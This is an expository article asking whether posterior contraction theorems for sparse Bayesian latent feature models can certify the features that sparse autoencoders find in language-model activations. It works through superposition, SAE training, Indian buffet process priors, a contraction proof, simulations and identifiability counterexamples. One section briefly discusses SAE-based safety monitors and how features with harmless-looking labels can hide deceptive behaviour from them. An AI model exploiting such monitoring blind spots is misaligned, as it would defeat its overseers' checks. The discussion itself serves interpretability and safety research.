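# Can posterior contraction theorems for sparse latent feature models certify the features found in neural activations?

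## Features, activations and what a certificate would have to show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few components from a long list. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs on language models and then label the components, for example as marking French text or a refusal. Bayesian statisticians work on a related problem, inferring hidden components from noisy data. For some models, they have proved posterior contraction theorems, which state that as data accumulate, the method assigns nearly all its probability to values close to the truth. If such a theorem applied to SAEs, researchers could say that the components are the right ones and how far off they might be.

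### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At a given layer, the model's state for a token is a vector of d numbers, called its activation. A text of T tokens yields T activations at that layer, which are the data.

Reading an activation one coordinate at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

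The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each property of the input ("mentions a dog") corresponds to a fixed direction in the d-dimensional space, and the activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the properties present, each scaled by the strength of its property. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network uses more than d of these directions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and a reading along one picks up interference from others.

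*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two small cases that show how a network might store more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, and how this can fail if they are not. In the first case, two on/off features, each present independently with probability p, are stored in a single number by adding 1 for the first and subtracting 1 for the second. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p², or one token in ten thousand at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. In the second case, three features are stored as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, with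 a positive value, a simple decoder recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from an empty input.

Researchers have not settled how much of this holds in large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks but called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. For example, if two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions don't overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues also list representations that are not linear.

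Written as an equation, the picture is

x = Dz + ε.

Here x is the activation for one token. The dictionary D is a table with d rows and K columns, and each column is a direction, or atom. The code z lists K weights, at most k of them nonzero, and ε is the part of x that the weighted sum of atoms leaves out. Superposition makes the dictionary overcomplete, meaning that K exceeds d. Each token has its own x and z, but all T tokens share one D. An analyst sees only the x's and has to infer both D and the codes. Some ambiguity is unavoidable and harmless, since reordering the columns along with their weights, or doubling an atom while halving its weight, leaves x unchanged.

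The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. The statistical meaning is a component of the data in the equation, one atom with its weights, while in interpretability the word means the property of the input that the component supposedly represents. An argument about the equation alone applies only to features in the statistical sense.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds its dictionary

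An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the code from the activation,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, and the columns of W_dec serve as the estimated atoms. Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to minimise the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Counting the nonzero weights would be a more direct penalty, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the count is flat almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Shrinking every weight and lengthening every atom to compensate would lower the L1 penalty without making the code sparser, so designers fix each atom's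 length at one. The penalty still reduces the weights of atoms that ought to be active. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of the code.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Their dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 atoms, with a target of 80 or 160 active atoms per token, so at most one atom in a hundred is active at a time. Their variant learns a separate activation threshold for each atom. Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best code for each x separately, which is too slow at this size. The SAE's encoder instead computes a code in a single pass.

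The training loss does not compare the learned dictionary with a true D. It is low for any dictionary that rebuilds the activations from few atoms, and several quite different dictionaries may do that about equally well. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from this concern, citing earlier findings that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries and codes.

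### Why the labels have to be right

People want to use SAE features to monitor and steer models, where a wrong feature would matter more than if features were only a source of ideas about what a network might be doing. Barez et al. sketch a monitor that breaks each activation into SAE features and traces how these influence one another. It halts the model and calls a human when, say, features labelled "explosives" start driving features related to potassium nitrate. In steering, an operator changes a feature's weight to change the model's behaviour. He et al. ran a scripted refusal through the model, picked out the features that were active most often and most strongly on the refusing words, and used features selected this way to push the model towards refusing.

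Both uses depend on features matching their labels. If a feature fires on most but not all instances of a concept, a monitor built on it will miss the rest without warning. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that fails to fire on the word "short" because a more specific feature fires instead. They also imagine a safety team that inspects the thousand features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and declares the model safer, even though features with harmless-looking descriptions produce the behaviour. For now, they advise presenting SAE features as one workable approximate decomposition and not as the true features, which is the stronger claim a certificate would justify.

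### Priors, posteriors and a coin

A coin with an unknown probability of heads, θ, can illustrate the statistical terms. A Bayesian begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ before any tosses. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 alike. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses under each value of θ, which for h heads in n tosses is θ^h(1 − θ)^(n−h). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data. With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.13. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.014.

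Contraction theorems apply to this procedure what *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* (Castillo, 2024) calls the frequentist analysis of posteriors. They assume that a true value θ₀ generated the data and describe where the posterior goes as n grows. The posterior is consistent if, for any fixed distance, the probability it gives to values further than that from θ₀ tends to zero. A contraction rate is a sharper statement because the distance shrinks as n grows. Castillo defines a sequence ε_n as a contraction rate around θ₀ if the expected posterior probability of the values further than ε_n from θ₀ tends to zero. For the coin, any ε_n that shrinks a little more slowly than 1/√n is a contraction rate, so each further decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many tosses.

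The phrase "further than ε_n" in that definition presupposes a way of measuring distance, and a theorem is only as informative as the distance it uses. For a coin, any sensible prior stops mattering after enough tosses, but *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) points out that the rate depends heavily on the prior in nonparametric models, where the number of unknowns has no fixed limit. These include feature models with an unknown number of features, such as those built on the Indian buffet process, a prior over which features each object has, with no limit on the number of features.

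A parameter is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, perhaps up to harmless changes such as relabelling. Suppose we repeatedly toss two coins together, with biases a and b, and record the number of heads each time. The long-run frequencies of two heads and of no heads are ab and (1 − a)(1 − b), which determine the two biases but not which coin has which. The biases are therefore identifiable up to relabelling. If we record only whether both coins came up heads, the data determine only the product ab. Biases of 0.7 and 0.5 give a product of 0.35, and so do biases of 1 and 0.35. With more tosses, the posterior concentrates around the curve ab = 0.35 as fast as it did for the single coin, but along the curve it stays as spread out as the prior made it. A contraction theorem for the product would be true here, but it would not show that the posterior finds either bias.

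Lorraine Schwartz proved in a classical theorem that if the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the distribution that produced the data, the posterior concentrates on that distribution. Recovering the parameter from the distribution is a separate step, which identifiability allows. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) make this distinction central to the theory in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*. For activations, the distribution is that of x and the parameter of interest is D.

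### What a certificate needs

A certificate is a theorem, together with checks on its assumptions, that justifies saying a given set of recovered features is correct within a stated error. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses the word in a weaker sense. It replaces a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions, runs the remaining layers as usual, and derives an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss. The bound is the sum of the patched model's loss, the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, an allowance for inputs that need atoms missing from a calibration sample, and a margin for sampling error. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the bound is lower than the loss of uniform guessing, so it is informative. But the paper explicitly leaves aside whether individual features are interpretable, and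 any dictionary that reconstructs well enough would pass. In grading evidence, Shi and colleagues distinguish substituting a reconstruction without changing the model's behaviour from recovering the directions themselves.

A certificate for features has to meet five requirements.

1. The theorem's conclusion must concern the features themselves. The estimated atoms have to approach the true columns of D, up to order and scale, and the codes have to approach the true codes. Convergence of some summary of them, like the product of the two biases, is not enough.

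2. The theorem must hold in a data regime that networks meet. Contraction theorems describe what happens as n grows, often while other quantities grow at prescribed speeds. A language model comes with a fixed d, a K in the tens of thousands or more, perhaps a hundred active features per token, and as many tokens as the budget allows. If the error bound at those sizes is larger than the largest possible error, the theorem is true and useless.

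3. Someone must be able to check the assumptions on activations. Castillo works mostly with well-specified models, in which some setting of the parameters really did generate the data. For x = Dz + ε this may involve how many features are active, how they depend on one another and what the noise looks like, and nobody observes z or ε directly. Shi and colleagues allow one alternative to assumptions that hold, namely a robustness result that covers their violation, and they add that a recognisable label on a feature is no evidence of either.

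4. The guarantee must cover the algorithm that actually ran. A posterior is a distribution over all possible dictionaries, whereas SAE training returns a single dictionary, reached by gradient descent on a loss that need not correspond to the theorem's prior and likelihood. Even committed Bayesians often have to approximate the posterior in large models, and the approximation then needs a convergence proof of its own.

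5. Something must connect the statistical component to a human meaning. A perfectly recovered atom is still a list of d numbers. Its label comes from people or language models reading the passages on which it fires, and a plausible label can be wrong about what the network does with the feature. Barez and colleagues propose interventions to test this: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether its effects stay within the concept. These are experiments on the network, and no theorem about x = Dz + ε can stand in for them.

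## How the contraction theorem for binary latent features works

*Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) proves a contraction theorem for a model in which each object has or lacks each of an unknown number of features. Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true similarity matrix, which counts the features each pair of objects shares. An earlier theorem in *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes* (Chen, Gao and Zhao, 2015) reached the same kind of conclusion but needed far more data as the number of objects grew. Li and colleagues kept the central inequality of that proof and added a sparsity condition.

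### The model and its similarity matrix

The data are n samples, each a list of p numbers, one per object. In Li and colleagues' application the objects are cancer patients and the samples are proteins, so one sample records the level of one protein in all p patients. The model is

X^T = ZA + E.

The matrix Z has a row for each object and a column for each feature, with a 1 where the object has the feature and a 0 where it doesn't. The matrix A has a row for each feature and a column for each sample. Each entry of A is the amount that the feature adds to the sample for every object that has the feature. The matrix E is noise. All entries of A and E are independent normal variables with mean zero, and in the theorem both variances are known and equal to 1.

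Since A is random with a known distribution, it can drop out of the problem. For one sample, the p numbers are Za + e, where a lists the K amounts for that sample. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so the sample has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

ZZ^T + I,

where I is the identity matrix, the contribution of the noise. The n samples are independent draws from this distribution.

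Suppose there are three objects and two features. Object 1 has only the first feature, object 3 has only the second, and object 2 has both. The rows of ZZ^T are (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each diagonal entry is the number of features an object has, and each off-diagonal entry is the number of features two objects share. Objects 1 and 3 share no features, so their values are uncorrelated across samples, while object 2's values are correlated with those of both. The theorem concerns ZZ^T rather than Z because the distribution of the data depends on Z only through ZZ^T. Reordering the columns of Z, for example, leaves ZZ^T unchanged.

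### The Indian buffet process as a prior

The prior on Z must leave the number of columns open. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) starts from a finite version with L candidate features. Each candidate has a frequency π drawn from a Beta(α/L, 1) distribution, which puts most of its weight near zero when L is large. Each of the p objects then receives the feature with probability π, independently of the other objects. The expected number of ones in the whole matrix is pα/(1 + α/L), which stays below pα however large L is. As L grows, almost all candidates belong to no object. Deleting these empty columns and letting L go to infinity gives the Indian buffet process (IBP).

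The name comes from an equivalent procedure in which customers (the objects) walk along a buffet with infinitely many dishes (the features). The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes, a random count with mean α. The jth customer takes each previously tried dish with probability m/j, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson(α/j) number of new dishes. Later customers are therefore more likely to take popular dishes, but they always have some chance of trying a new one. Each object has α features on average. The total number of features across p objects averages αH_p, where H_p = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p, so it grows only logarithmically with p. With α = 2 and 50 objects, the average total is about 9.

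Both contraction theorems put a Gamma(1, 1) prior on α and average over it. Ghilotti et al. (2025) single out gamma mixtures of IBPs as unusually tractable, and the probability of a matrix with K nonempty columns does have a simple formula here:

Π(Z) = (H_p + 1)^−(K+1) × ∏ (p − m_k)! (m_k − 1)! / p!

The product runs over the columns, and m_k is the number of objects that have feature k.

### How much prior probability the truth has

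As in Schwartz's theorem, the prior must give the true matrix Z* enough probability. The data must also distinguish Z* from matrices far from it. The proof treats these two requirements separately and then combines them.

In the formula for the prior, a column with m ones contributes the factor

(p − m)! (m − 1)! / p! = 1 / (m · C(p, m)),

where C(p, m) is the number of ways to choose m objects out of p. All columns with the same number of ones have the same probability, so the more such columns there are, the less each one gets. For p = 50 there are about ten billion columns with 10 ones, and the factor is about e^−25. For 25 ones there are more than ten thousand times as many columns, and the factor is about e^−36. The factors multiply across columns. If Z* has ten features, its prior probability is about e^−272 when each belongs to 10 objects and e^−376 when each belongs to 25.

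Li and colleagues state their sparsity condition for a sequence of true matrices, one for each sample size. Let s be the largest number of objects that share any one feature. The sequence is sparse if s/p tends to 0 as n grows. This limits the ones in each column of Z, whereas an SAE limits the number of features active on each token. For sparse sequences, they prove that

Π(Z = Z*) ≥ exp(−C s K log(p + 1))

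for some positive constant C. The exponent has roughly the size of a description of the matrix: K columns, up to s ones in each, and about log p to specify the position of each one. If half the objects share every feature, the prior probability is instead at most exp(−CKp), with a different constant. Chen and colleagues, who did not assume sparsity, could guarantee only exp(−CpK²). For 1,000 objects, ten features and s = 10, the exponents are about 700 under sparsity, 10,000 for half-full columns and 100,000 in Chen and colleagues' bound, leaving the constants aside.

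### A test that separates the truth from distant alternatives

The next step is to determine how well the data can distinguish Z* from matrices whose similarity matrix is more than a distance r from Z*Z*^T. Li and colleagues measure this distance by the spectral norm of the difference. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

Their test uses the sample covariance Σ̂, the average of x x^T over all samples x, written as column vectors. It rejects Z* if Σ̂ is more than r/2 away from the covariance that Z* implies, Σ* = Z*Z*^T + I. Nobody could run this test in practice because it requires knowing Z*, but the proof only needs such a test to exist.

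The test can err by rejecting Z* when Z* is true, which happens only if Σ̂ lands more than r/2 from the true covariance. It can also accept Z* when a distant Z is true. In that case the true covariance Σ is more than r from Σ*, yet Σ̂ is within r/2 of Σ*, so Σ̂ must again be more than r/2 from the true covariance. Either way, the sample covariance has to be badly wrong. For normal data, a standard inequality limits how often this happens. For any t ≥ 0,

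‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ < (c√(p/n) + t/√n) ‖Σ‖

except with probability at most exp(−c′t²), as long as the bracket is at most 1. Here c and c′ are fixed constants. The term c√(p/n) reflects the ordinary difficulty of estimating a p-by-p covariance from n samples. A larger t makes the bound looser but failures rarer. The factor ‖Σ‖ enters because the error scales with the size of the covariance.

Li and colleagues use this inequality three times. With t = √p, the probability of wrongly rejecting Z* is at most exp(−Cp), which vanishes as the number of objects grows. For alternatives with ‖Σ‖ at least twice ‖Σ*‖, the probability of wrongly accepting Z* is at most exp(−Cn). Li and colleagues leave t adjustable for the remaining alternatives because the prior determines how large t must be.

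### The inequality that combines them

Chen and colleagues proved a discrete version of Schwartz's theorem that connects the test to the posterior. Let U be the set of distant alternatives, and let φ equal 1 if the test rejects Z* and 0 if it accepts. Then

E*[Π(U | X)] ≤ E*[φ] + sup E_Z[1 − φ] / Π(ZZ^T = Z*Z*^T).

E* is the average over data sets that Z* generates, E_Z is the average over data sets that another matrix Z generates, and the supremum is over all Z in U. The left side is the expected posterior probability of being far from the truth. The right side is the probability of a wrong rejection, plus the largest probability of a wrong acceptance divided by the prior probability of the true similarity matrix.

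The proof uses the ratio R(Z), which is the likelihood of Z divided by the likelihood of Z*. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of U is the prior-weighted sum of R(Z) over U, divided by the same sum over all matrices. Every matrix with the true similarity matrix has R(Z) = 1, so the denominator is at least the total prior probability of those matrices.

The proof then splits the possible data sets by the outcome of the test. Where the test rejects Z*, the posterior probability of U is at most 1, so these data sets contribute at most E*[φ]. Where it accepts Z*, the proof averages the numerator over data from Z*. Multiplying by R(Z) turns this into an average over data from Z, so each Z in U contributes its prior probability times E_Z[1 − φ]. The sum is at most the largest E_Z[1 − φ] over Z in U, and dividing by the bound on the denominator gives the second term.

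The argument relies on Z being discrete. For a continuous parameter, a prior usually gives any single value zero probability, so Schwartz's theorem uses a neighbourhood of the truth. Chen and colleagues also need neighbourhoods when the two variances are unknown, because variances are continuous. They get the same rates under extra conditions on the true variances, their priors and the number of samples.

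The size of the radius also follows from the inequality. The probability of a wrong acceptance must be much smaller than exp(−C s K log(p + 1)), the lower bound on the prior probability of the truth. Setting t to a large enough multiple of √(s K log(p + 1)) achieves this. Substituting that t into the bound on the sample covariance gives a radius of order (√p + √(s K log(p + 1)))/√n times ‖Σ*‖, which is essentially the contraction rate.

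### The rate and its conditions

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues takes a sparse sequence of true matrices, data from the model above and the gamma mixture of IBPs as the prior. It defines

ε = max{√p, √(s K log(p + 1))} / √n × max{1, ‖Z*Z*^T‖},

where K is the true number of features. If ε tends to 0 as n grows, the expected posterior probability that ZZ^T lies within Cε of Z*Z*^T tends to 1, for some constant C that the theorem does not specify.

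The entries of a similarity matrix are whole numbers, so two different similarity matrices differ by at least 1 in some entry, which makes their spectral distance at least 1. Once Cε falls below 1, the ball around the true similarity matrix contains no other similarity matrix, so the posterior ends up with nearly all its probability on exactly the true one.

Corollary 1 replaces the norm ‖Z*Z*^T‖ with quantities that are easier to interpret. If an object has at most q features and at most s objects share each of them, every row of Z*Z*^T adds up to at most sq. The spectral norm of such a matrix cannot exceed its largest row sum, so

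max{√p, √(s K log(p + 1))} / √n × sq

is also a valid rate, provided that it tends to 0. Without a limit on the number of features per object, q can be as large as K. If q stays constant as the data grow, the last factor is just s, up to a constant.

The paper's headline result, in Remark 2, needs three further conditions:

- q is constant.
- s grows no faster than log(p + 1).
- s K log(p + 1) grows no faster than p.

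The rate is then √p log(p + 1)/√n, and the posterior contracts if p(log p)² = o(n), meaning that p(log p)²/n tends to 0. Li and colleagues write that n need only grow "a little bit faster" than p. Chen and colleagues needed p³ = o(n), even for a fixed number of features. Increasing p from 100 to 1,000 objects multiplies p³ by 1,000 but p(log(p + 1))² by only about 22.

Most of this gain comes from the norm. If m objects share a feature, ‖Z*Z*^T‖ is at least m, so the norm grows in proportion to p when a fixed fraction of the objects share some feature. With K fixed, the same argument would then give a rate of order p√p/√n, which tends to 0 only if p³ = o(n), as in the earlier theorem. Sparsity removes the extra factor of p from this rate. The improved bound on the prior matters more when the number of features also grows, because it keeps the term with K from dominating.

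The conditions in Remark 2 are stricter than the general definition of sparsity suggests. For a million objects, log(p + 1) is only about 14. The third condition also limits the total number of ones in Z*, which is at most sK, to a multiple of p/log(p + 1). The average number of features per object must therefore tend to zero, so in the limit almost every object has no features. Corollary 1 covers a less extreme case, in which sK may grow in proportion to p and objects can keep a constant average number of features. If the other two conditions still hold, the requirement becomes p(log p)³ = o(n), which is only slightly stronger.

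### Two simulation studies

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data, for which they knew the true matrix. They generated Z* with ten features, each belonging to at most ten objects, and varied the numbers of objects and samples. They explored the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves among candidate matrices and in the long run visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran 11 linked chains for 1,000 steps, some on flattened versions of the posterior to avoid getting stuck, and recorded the final matrix. The table gives the average of ‖ZZ^T − Z*Z*^T‖ over 40 repetitions.

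| Samples (n) | 50 objects | 100 objects | 150 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.3 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

An average error below 1 means that many runs recovered the similarity matrix exactly. For 150 objects and 100 samples, the mean error was 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is consistent with 30 exact runs and 10 runs with an error of 1. The average number of features fell from 12 to 14 at n = 20 to about 10.3 at n = 100, where the true number was 10.

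The error does not grow with the number of objects, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the inference is robust in high dimensions. But adding objects in this study mostly adds empty rows, which makes it easier to keep the error stable. Ten features with at most ten objects each give at most 100 ones, so with 150 objects at least 50 have no features.

The simulated posterior is also much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. For n = 100, p = 50, s = 10 and K = 10, s K log(p + 1) is about 393, so ε is about twice ‖Z*Z*^T‖. If C is 1, the ball of radius Cε includes the zero matrix, which corresponds to no features. If some feature belongs to ten objects, the norm is at least 10, and getting ε below 1 would take more than 39,000 samples, whereas the simulation came close to exact recovery with 100. These results support using the posterior at this scale, but they do not test the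 rate, which by itself would not certify anything here.

In a second study, Li and colleagues fixed n = 100, p = 50 and K = 10 and made the true matrix gradually denser.

| s | s/p | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 5.45 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.96 | 5.15 |
| 23 | 0.46 | 20.2 | 26.9 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 24.6 | 19.1 |

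The error rises from 0.1 at s = 15 to 24.6 at s = 25. Part of the rise occurs because a denser matrix has a larger norm. If every feature belongs to exactly s objects, ‖Z*Z*^T‖ is at least 45 at s = 15 and at least 125 at s = 25. Relative to those values, the error still rises from about 0.2% to about 20%.

The deterioration appears uneven across runs. At s = 23 the standard deviation exceeds the mean, so some runs must have gone badly wrong while others stayed much closer. The posterior may have been spread out or centred in the wrong place, or the algorithm may have failed to reach the region where the posterior was concentrated, and the results don't show which. The theorem concerns only the exact posterior, so it cannot rule out a failure of the algorithm.

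Li and colleagues then used these results to judge an analysis of real data, the levels of 157 proteins in 100 patients with five types of cancer. In the fitted matrix, the most common feature belongs to 31 patients, so s/p is about 0.31. Errors were small in the simulations with s/p at 0.30, so they argue that the posterior should be highly concentrated at the truth if the estimated sparsity is close to the real one. But the estimate of s comes from the same fit whose accuracy is in question. The simulated data also came from the model, with known variances, whereas the protein data may not follow the model and the analysis had to estimate the variances.

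### What a tree-structured prior adds

The IBP treats objects as interchangeable, although an analyst may know that some are related, such as patients with the same subtype of cancer. The phylogenetic IBP encodes this knowledge in a tree with the objects as its leaves. Each feature starts switched off at the root and may switch on along any branch, with a higher probability on longer branches. Once it switches on, every object below that point has it. Objects close together in the tree therefore tend to share features.

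Chen and colleagues analysed a tree that divides the objects into two equal groups. The formulas here use Li and colleagues' notation, with n for the number of samples and p for the number of objects; Chen and colleagues use the reverse. For the plain IBP, they bound the squared Frobenius error, the sum of the squared differences between entries, by a multiple of K⁴p³/n, provided that pK²/n tends to 0. With a suitable tree, the bound improves to K^(4−2β)p³/n, where β is between 0 and 1 and the number of features that occur in both groups is at most of order K^(1−β). If 10 out of 100 features occur in both groups, β is one half and the bound on the squared error is 100 times smaller. The improved bound also requires that K^(2β) grow no faster than p and that pK^(2−2β)/n tend to 0.

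A wrong tree gives the same contraction rate as the plain IBP. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 192 objects and 20 samples, the average error, adjusted for the number of objects, was 18.9 for the IBP, 6.8 with a correct tree and 16.2 with a wrong one. With 100 samples, all three errors were between 3.8 and 4.0, so the tree made little difference. With 384 objects and 20 samples, a wrong tree did worse than the IBP, with an error of 32.3 against 27.8.

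Li and colleagues' theorem also covers tree priors, as long as the branches leading to individual objects do not become arbitrarily short. The theorem gives the same rate with or without the tree, so it does not capture the advantage that Chen and colleagues found.

### More objects than samples

The rate ε is always at least √(p/n), so it can tend to 0 only if the number of objects, p, becomes negligible compared with the number of samples, n. Li and colleagues leave open the case where p is much larger than n, and expect that a theorem for it would need further assumptions about the true matrix. In their simulations the posterior did reasonably well with 50 samples and 150 objects, which the theorem does not explain.

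It is also unclear whether the rates are optimal. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had established the optimal rate for any method in this binary model, so the IBP posterior's rate had no benchmark. Li and colleagues ask whether further assumptions could improve their rate.

The theorem has also not yet been extended to features that vary in strength. *Poisson Latent Feature Calculus for Generalized Indian Buffet Processes* (James, 2014) shows how to build and analyse priors in which the nonzero entries of the matrix can be counts or real numbers instead of ones. Li and colleagues suggest extending their theorem to a model with real-valued entries, in which the binary matrix only marks which entries are nonzero. The lower bound on the prior probability of the truth would have to change, because a continuous prior gives any exact set of real values probability zero.

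A prior that works well for estimating the similarity matrix may not work well for other quantities. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, notes that good priors in high dimensions often depend on the quantity being estimated, and that in some cases theory shows they must. Li and colleagues leave open how accurately the posterior can recover Z* itself, and propose measuring the error by counting the entries where two feature matrices differ.

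## What the data determine: similarity, individual features and their number

Li and colleagues prove their theorem for ZZ^T, although they write in their abstract that the posterior converges to the true latent feature matrix Z. Certifying the features would require Z itself. Chen and colleagues name only one ambiguity, the order of the columns, which is harmless. But matrices with quite different features, and even different numbers of features, can also have the same ZZ^T.

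### Three objects, two explanations

Suppose there are three objects, and write each feature as the set of objects that have it. The table compares two possible feature matrices.

| | Three pairs | One shared, three private |
|---|---|---|
| Features | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,2,3}, {1}, {2}, {3} |
| Number of features | 3 | 4 |
| Features each object has | 2 | 2 |
| Features any two objects share | 1 | 1 |

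Both matrices give the same ZZ^T, with 2 in every diagonal entry and 1 everywhere else. The distribution of the data depends on Z only through ZZ^T, so the two matrices have the same likelihood for every data set. By Bayes' rule, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, however many samples there are.

The formula for the gamma mixture of IBPs gives these odds. With three objects, H_p + 1 is 17/6. A column with two ones contributes a factor of 1/6, and a column with one or three ones contributes 1/3. With the columns in a fixed order, the prior probabilities of the two matrices are

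(17/6)^−4 × (1/6)^3 and (17/6)^−5 × (1/3)^4,

a ratio of 17 to 16. Since the order of the columns means nothing, all orders of the same columns should count as one answer. Three different columns have 6 orders and four have 24, so the odds become 17 × 6 to 16 × 24, or 17 to 64.

Only two sets of features give this similarity matrix, the three pairs and the four features. As samples accumulate, the posterior therefore approaches 21% for the pairs and 79% for the four features, whichever set produced the data. If the pairs produced it, the posterior eventually gives more probability to the wrong features and the wrong number of them.

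The diagonal of ZZ^T gives the number of features each object has, so any two matrices with the same ZZ^T also have the same total number of ones. A preference for fewer ones therefore can't decide between them. A preference for fewer features would choose the pairs here, but the IBP prior favors the alternative with more features.

The ambiguity also survives in large, sparse matrices. Suppose there are p objects and only these three have any features. The prior odds for the pairs are then

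(H_p + 1) × p(p − 2) / (8(p − 1)²),

which is close to (H_p + 1)/8 when p is large. With 1,000 objects the odds are 1.06 to 1, and with a million they are still only 1.9 to 1. These matrices meet all the conditions of Li and colleagues' headline result, since no object has more than two features and no feature belongs to more than three objects. With enough samples, the posterior will settle on the correct similarity matrix and, for 1,000 objects, remain almost evenly divided about the features behind it. Replacing each of the three objects with a group of objects that have identical features produces the same ambiguity for larger features.

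### When the similarity matrix determines the features

Under some conditions, ZZ^T determines a binary Z up to the order of its columns. The simplest condition is that every feature has at least one "pure" object, which has that feature and no others.

The proof recovers the features from the similarity matrix ZZ^T. A pure object has a diagonal entry of 1, so any other matrix with the same ZZ^T must also give it exactly one feature. The entry for two pure objects with different features is 0, so their features must also differ in the other matrix. Any other object's entry with a pure object is 1 if it has the pure object's feature and 0 otherwise, which determines every column. The other matrix can't have further features, because the features already found for each object add up to its diagonal entry.

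An analyst who knows ZZ^T can also check whether the condition holds. Objects with a diagonal entry of 1 fall into groups that share a feature. Every feature has a pure object if each object's diagonal entry equals the number of these groups with which it shares a feature. In the three-object example all diagonal entries are 2, so the check fails. Psychometricians use a similar condition when they infer skills from test answers. Each skill must have a question that requires only that skill.

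Pure objects are sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose every object has exactly two features. We can draw each feature as a point and each object as a line joining its two features, and the similarity matrix shows which lines meet. A theorem Hassler Whitney proved in 1932 implies that the matrix determines the whole drawing if the drawing is connected, has more than four points and never has two lines between the same points. The three-object example is the classic exception. The pairs form a triangle and the four features form a three-pointed star, but in both drawings every line meets every other, so both give the same matrix.

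All of this assumes that the variances are known. If the variance of the feature contributions is unknown, even ZZ^T is ambiguous, because listing every feature twice and halving that variance leaves the covariance of the data unchanged. Chen and colleagues' extension to unknown variances therefore has to rely on its priors and side conditions to exclude such alternatives. Li and colleagues' protein analysis estimated both variances, so the data alone could not have excluded them there either.

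### Rotation of real-valued loadings

A binary matrix leaves few alternatives because its entries can only be 0 or 1. Sparse Bayesian factor models replace it with a matrix B of real numbers, called loadings, most of which are zero. Each sample consists of p observed variables and has the form

x = Ba + e,

where a lists the values of K hidden factors for that sample and e is noise. The loading B_jk is the strength with which factor k affects variable j. If the factors are independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance σ², the covariance of x is BB^T + σ²I.

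Let Q be any K-by-K rotation, which here may include a reflection, so that QQ^T = I. Then

(BQ)(BQ)^T = BQQ^TB^T = BB^T.

The loadings BQ produce exactly the same distribution of the data as B, because a cloud of independent standard normal variables looks the same from every direction and so gives no way to identify the original axes.

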